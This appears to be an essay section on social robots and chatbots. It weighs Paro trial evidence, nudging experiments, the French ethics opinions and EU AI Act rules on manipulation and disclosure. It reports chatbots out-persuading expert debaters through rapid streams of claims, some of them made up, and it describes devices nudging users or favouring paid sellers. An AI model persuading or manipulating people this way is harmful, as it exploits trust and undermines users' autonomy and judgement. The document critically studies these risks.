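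### Devillers's conditions

Devillers tested machines with emotional abilities, including Nao and Pepper, at the Broca hospital and in retirement homes. She told the Assemblée nationale that a machine's appearance strongly affects what people project onto it. People think a robot that looks human is more intelligent than a piece of furniture or a shiny R2-D2 running the same software.

She also said that robots could do a lot for people with degenerative diseases who have become withdrawn. She sees Paro as closer to an expressive pet than to an empathic partner, and compares it to a child's comfort blanket. Unlike Turkle, she does not find it troubling in itself that a performance comforts someone.

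In 2018 she complained that emotion technology did "not work well at all" while start-ups were already selling it, and that no rules allowed anyone to refuse unproven devices meant to treat or monitor patients at home. Her conditions include independent evaluation, human supervision and long-term studies of how people and machines adapt to each other. A machine could also switch itself off after a set time and make clear that it is a machine. Like Tisseron, she worries that someone might get hurt trying to rescue a robot, so she wants elderly users to know that robots feel no pain.

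A care home could meet all these conditions and Turkle's objection would still apply, because a well-tested Paro that switched off after an hour would only be performing empathy. But Devillers gives the home a way to tell a better robot from a worse one, which Turkle does not.

### What the trials can test

The broadest recent evidence comes from Kim and Jeon, who reviewed 34 randomised trials of care robots with 2,476 participants in 17 countries. Eleven of the trials used Paro. The table gives four of their seven outcomes. A positive effect size favours the robot, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

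| Outcome | Trials | People | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety and delusions | 6 | 650 | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | Low |
| Agitation (Paro only) | 4 | 484 | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | Very low |
| Depression | 7 | 620 | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | Very low |
| Quality of life | 5 | 472 | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | Very low |

Kim and Jeon found a statistically significant effect only on neuropsychiatric symptoms. When they left out each of the six trials in turn, the effect lost significance in five cases. They estimated that the effect in a new care home could range from −0.42 to 1.30, so the robot could make symptoms worse there. In one day-care group, quality of life was lower with Paro than without it. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use. An earlier analysis by Ong and colleagues was more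 favourable. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* reports that it covered 14 studies and found less agitation and better mood, but no change in depression or quality of life.

One problem with these trials is that participants and staff always know who has a robot. One solution is to give some residents a Paro that is switched off. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, cite an Australian trial in which residents with Paro were more engaged and less agitated whether it was on or off. If that result is right, much of the comfort may come from holding something soft rather than from simulated empathy. At a meeting in 2009, Turkle heard a nurse call Paro "a new and fancier teddy bear".

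Inoue and colleagues ran a trial in six Japanese group homes for people with dementia. Staff put Paro on a table in the common room for an hour, either once or three times a week for a month, and otherwise did not intervene. Among the 85 residents in the final analysis, symptoms improved more with three sessions a week than with one, but the difference on a questionnaire was not statistically significant (−1.98 points, confidence interval −4.10 to 0.15). The burden carers reported fell significantly more with three sessions, by 3.29 points.

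This is weak evidence that Paro works. Every resident had some time with the robot, so the trial could compare only more exposure with less. The pandemic ended the trial early, well short of the planned 147 participants, and the two groups differed from the start. The chief care workers who filled in the questionnaires presumably knew how often Paro had been on the table. Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, is a co-author, although he took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

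Inoue and colleagues suggest that carers who feel less burdened may have more patience and energy for residents, but Turkle would expect some of them, like Tim, to find it easier to walk away. Researchers could find out which happens by recording family visits and the minutes staff spend with residents over a year or two. The Japanese trial recorded neither, and most of the trials in Kim and Jeon's review took their measurements within 16 weeks.

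Turkle's other premises are harder to test in this way. In *A Seal That Heals*, Ohno, Zeid and Hung (2025) studied ten residents with dementia in a Canadian care home during group sessions with Paro and reported delight and "emotional validation". Turkle could accept these findings, since Miriam felt the same. Feeling understood does not show that the robot understands, and measuring mood cannot establish whether good care requires someone who understands.

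Paro also cannot talk, so trials with it reveal little about robots that answer in words. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* includes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness and depression improved more among the 30 who had an AI care robot. It also covers interviews with 17 people in London and eight patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a companion robot that uses a language model. They saw its value as company but worried that it would replace human contact.

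## Manipulation and what should be regulated

In the podcast that April transcribed, Devillers explains her worry about talking machines with the example of a Google Home that orders a pizza when someone says they would like one. The device has to pick a seller, and the customer can't tell from its helpful voice whether that seller paid to be chosen.

Devillers explained the power of such a voice with a distinction, popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A spoken suggestion invites a quick answer, so people respond before asking whether it is true or who profits from it. She wanted manufacturers to reveal where a device sends its data and who makes money from it.

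The pizza trick would work even with a speaker that showed no concern for anyone. But simulated empathy matters if Tisseron is right that people are less critical of suggestions from a machine they feel close to.

### The nudging experiments

Devillers's team studied nudges, which are indirect suggestions that shift a person's choice without forbidding or ordering anything. A canteen nudges its customers when it puts fruit at eye level. The team worked on the project "Bad Nudge-Bad Robot?" with economists from RITM, a laboratory at Université Paris-Saclay. According to the project's description, devices like Google Home were "neither regulated nor evaluated".

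The first experiment took place in a private primary school. In *Nudges with conversational agents and social robots*, Mehenni, Kobylyanskaya and colleagues (2020) had 91 French-speaking children aged 5 to 10 talk with an adapted Google Home, the robot Pepper or a human. The children were playing a game about social preferences, which usually tests how people share things with others. The two machines influenced their choices more than the human did. Novelty may explain part of the result, since a talking robot is more exciting than another adult at school.

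The team also labelled the children's emotions and tried to detect them automatically from their voices, so that a future system could adapt its nudges to the user. To measure this kind of manipulation, researchers have to build something capable of it, and a company could use the same design to sell things.

The results with adults were different. *Corpus Design for Studying Linguistic Nudges in Human-Computer Spoken Interactions* (Kalashnikova, Pajak and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot with 49 people, in which the researchers thought that a machine might influence people as much as a human could. *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans* (Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers, 2024) reports a study of 98 French speakers recruited through a cultural association in Paris. Participants first rated in writing, from 1 to 5, how willing they were to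 adopt seven ecological habits, such as buying an electric car or French green beans. They then talked to a Pepper robot or a Google Home, both controlled by team members, or to one of three women from the research team. All used the same script.

The speaker, robot or woman asked the seven questions again, each time after a nudge for or against the habit. In one nudge against French beans, participants heard the claim that the soil was unsuitable, so farmers had to use pesticides that could damage people's health. The women shifted ratings significantly on four questions: beans, electric cars, tote bags and electric scooters. The robot did so only on beans and cars, and the smart speaker only on bags and scooters. Nudges against ecological habits changed ratings on three questions and nudges in favour on two, so nudges could move people away from the fashionable view. Kalashnikova and her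 co-authors suspect that some participants exaggerated their green intentions in the written survey.

Counting significant results like this is a rough way to compare a human with a robot. The groups were unequal, as the researchers acknowledge, and 21 tests will produce about one false positive on average. Nobody rated the habits twice without hearing a nudge in between. Some ratings may have changed just because people were saying a number aloud instead of writing it down.

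The two main experiments do not contradict each other, because the participants' ages, tasks and questions all differed. But neither provides much evidence about today's machines. The devices in the adult study could not depart from their script to answer a question, and participants talking to the smart speaker became irritated and lost interest.

### Persuasion by current chatbots

Current chatbots can answer almost any question, and they are more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again.

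The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. Professional canvassers moved people 5.9 points less than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence. Devillers's reassurance in 2020 that talking machines fooled hardly anyone therefore no longer holds for persuasion.

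Simulated empathy was probably not the main reason for AI's success in changing opinions. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Participants then rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their sense that it understood them also fell, but only about half as much. They found the slower AI more human, even though it was less persuasive.

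The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This fits Devillers's point about speed, because a rapid stream of claims leaves little time to examine any of them.

The experiments did not test Tisseron's theory, since the participants had no prior relationship with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year might therefore be easier to persuade than the participants were.

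The effects also faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. But a user who is attached to a chatbot comes back every day, and the chatbot can repeat the message.

### The 2020 exchange on rules and parents

Mabille, the podcast's host, asked Devillers and Tisseron whether robots needed a law of their own. Devillers immediately objected to giving robots rights. An earlier European report had suggested that legal personality for robots might be worth considering, which she called "absolutely terrible". Ysens de France, the third guest and a lawyer who studies military robots, warned that if the law treats a robot as a person, responsibility can shift from humans to the machine. In the pizza example, the customer's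 complaint would then be against the loudspeaker.

Devillers wanted a rule that people must know whether they are talking to a machine. She praised California for having one and said she and others were pushing for the same in Europe. The Californian law was narrower than she implied, because it covered only bots that misled people about being bots in order to sell something or influence a vote.

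She also thought companies were putting devices on the market too quickly, before anyone had checked them. Start-ups move faster than the law, so she wanted ethical guidelines and experiments to come first and show what the law should forbid. She was sceptical about software that reads emotions from faces, and cited American researchers who asked what use it was with an error rate of 30%. She looked for common rules to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a new international body with 15 members, which had appointed her to its group on the future of work.

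Tisseron welcomed all this but mocked the message that good people could sleep soundly while committees prepared laws to protect them. His comparison with the cars of 1920 was partly an argument for regulation, since he added that the state had left car-making to the manufacturers for fifty years and must not do the same with robots. He also wanted to warn parents immediately that a smart speaker can collect data without their noticing, that children may tell it things the family would rather keep private, and that a child may form a special relationship with it.

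Tisseron took his examples from advertising. One Amazon advertisement showed children spending the day with only a smart speaker for company, until their father appeared at bedtime. Tisseron said another campaign told American parents that, since experts had convinced them screens were harmful, they should buy a speaker instead. He thought speakers were at least as dangerous as screens for young children. He thought the worst case was a programme on a screen that told a child to talk to a speaker, which turned the child into a link between two machines.

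Tisseron said that smart speakers were not for children under three, or even under six, and Devillers replied that the two of them were "completely in agreement". Tisseron had already extended his "3-6-9-12" guidelines to talking machines in *L'emprise insidieuse des machines parlantes*. One reason he gave for caution was that children develop a theory of mind, the understanding that others have thoughts of their own, only at around four and a half.

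The age limit of six is a sensible precaution, but it isn't based on measurement, and neither of them cited a study of how speakers affect children under six. The school experiment by Devillers's team gives some support to the idea that children need protection, but most of its age range was above six. A seven-year-old may also need protection from nudges.

Devillers and Tisseron differed over who should act. Devillers hoped that theatre, art and public debate would teach people what robots are. She did not want to let experts decide for everybody or to leave the job to parents. Tisseron did not object to plays and debates, but he saw no need to wait for years of committee meetings before telling parents to keep speakers away from toddlers.

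### Two French ethics opinions

French ethics committees took up many of the same concerns. Devillers co-wrote opinion no. 3, on conversational agents, which the national pilot committee for digital ethics published in 2021. This opinion and a later one on generative AI recommended that the authorities regulate chatbots in children's toys and "deadbots", which imitate people who have died.

The ethics committee of the CNRS, known as COMETS, turned to attachment three years later. In COMETS's *Le phénomène d'attachement aux robots dits « sociaux »* (2024), its opinion no. 2024-46, the committee endorsed the earlier recommendations for industry and government. It addressed its own five recommendations to public research:

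- train researchers in the ethical issues
- question the purpose of giving robots a human form or simulated emotions
- run large, long-term studies of users and of their relations with other people
- bring psychologists, lawyers and other disciplines into this work
- set up an observatory to collect data on how people use social robots

COMETS directly criticised public laboratories, whose researchers model laughter and hesitation to make machines seem more human. Companies can then use the results in their products. The committee thought few of these researchers had fully considered the effects on users. This criticism applies to affective computing in general, which is Devillers's own field, although she had been writing about its ethics for years.

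The committee consulted eleven people, including Tisseron and executives from two robotics companies but not Devillers. The opinion cites both Tisseron and Devillers, but its bibliography does not include Turkle. Tisseron is the committee's source for the slide from anthropomorphism to animism and for the story of the soldiers and their bomb-disposal machines. The committee took the story from a newspaper interview with him, so the opinion does not independently confirm it.

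Devillers proposes that a manufacturer that programs a robot to change its user's behaviour, for example to help the user drink less or give up smoking, should have to say so and obtain consent, which the user can withdraw at any time. She also proposes that users should be able to find out where the robot's messages come from. In medicine, she says designers should prevent patients from trusting a robot too much or confusing it with a qualified doctor.

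The committee was careful to say that social robots were too recent for clear scientific conclusions about their effects, and it allowed that they might help lonely or shy people. It was less careful when it suggested that knowing how their machines work largely protects designers from becoming attached to them. Its next footnote describes students who helped Weizenbaum with ELIZA and tended to think the program understood them, and a Google engineer who declared the company's chatbot sentient.

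### What EU law requires in December 2026

The European Union has since written some of these demands into law. Its AI Act places duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems and does not give the systems legal personality, as Devillers wanted. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but kept the main rules on manipulation and disclosure.

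| Rule | Applies from | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions | February 2025 | Only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Ban on exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation | February 2025 | Same condition of significant harm |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | February 2025 | Exception for medical and safety reasons |
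| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2026 | Not needed where this is obvious |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating on them | August 2026 | Covers systems that use biometric data, such as the face or voice |
| Risk management, documentation and human oversight for permitted emotion recognition | December 2027 | Postponed by the Digital Omnibus |

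Devillers has therefore got the disclosure rule she asked for in 2020. It protects people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a human, but it will probably do little against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. The rule will do even less about attachment, since people who confide in ChatGPT already know it is a machine.

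Devillers's pizza example falls outside the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because ordering from one pizzeria instead of another is not a significant harm. The ban could more plausibly apply to a companion that manipulated a lonely user into debt. Consumer law is more relevant to the pizza example. Since 2022, EU rules on unfair commercial practices have required traders to disclose when payment affects the ranking of products in online search results. It is less clear whether a speaker that orders from a single seller is giving "search results".

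The rules on emotion also leave gaps. The ban on inferring emotions covers only work and education, so it would not stop a company from using the sadness detection in Amazon's patent to sell things through a home speaker. The company would have to tell users about the emotion recognition, but the sales technique would be illegal only if it met the conditions of another ban. A chatbot that infers sadness from typed words does not count as an emotion recognition system, because text is not biometric data. The Act also has no equivalent of Devillers's rule that a machine designed to change someone's habits needs that person's consent.

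Devillers's demand for checks before sale has not yet been met. The closest legal equivalent, the duties for high-risk systems, will apply to emotion recognition from December 2027 and to AI in some regulated products, which can include toys and medical devices, from August 2028. In Jourdin's programme of December 2026, she warned of "major risks" without safeguards and discussed whether AI could escape its creators and who would hold power in a world it dominated. She had complained about such frightening talk in 2020. The machines have changed enough since then to justify a change of tone, but a general call for safeguards is harder to compare with the law than her earlier proposals.

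Turkle's remedies have more to do with design and daily habits. Her objection to chatbots that say "I" implies that companies should stop making them talk as if they were someone. The AI Act does not require this, and a chatbot may still say "I" and "I'm sorry to hear that" after disclosing that it is an AI. Removing the first person might weaken users' attachment, but the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give little reason to expect it to make chatbots less persuasive. In *Reclaiming Conversation* (2015), Turkle also recommended keeping phones away from places where families talk, such as the dinner table. This would help with chatbots too, but only when someone else is there to talk to.

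Tisseron's warnings to parents have no direct counterpart in the AI Act, which sets no minimum age for talking to machines. His most ambitious proposal is that society should treat AI as a common good, to protect people's autonomy, critical thinking and freedom. The wording comes from Laurent Ottavi's introduction to the 2026 interview with Élucid, which does not explain whether this would mean public ownership, open models or stricter control of private companies. The proposal does address a problem that disclosure does not, which is that whoever controls a persuasive system can decide which positions it argues for, even if everybody has equal access to it. A public chatbot would have less reason to favour a pizzeria that pays, but a government would control it instead, and people could become just as attached to it.
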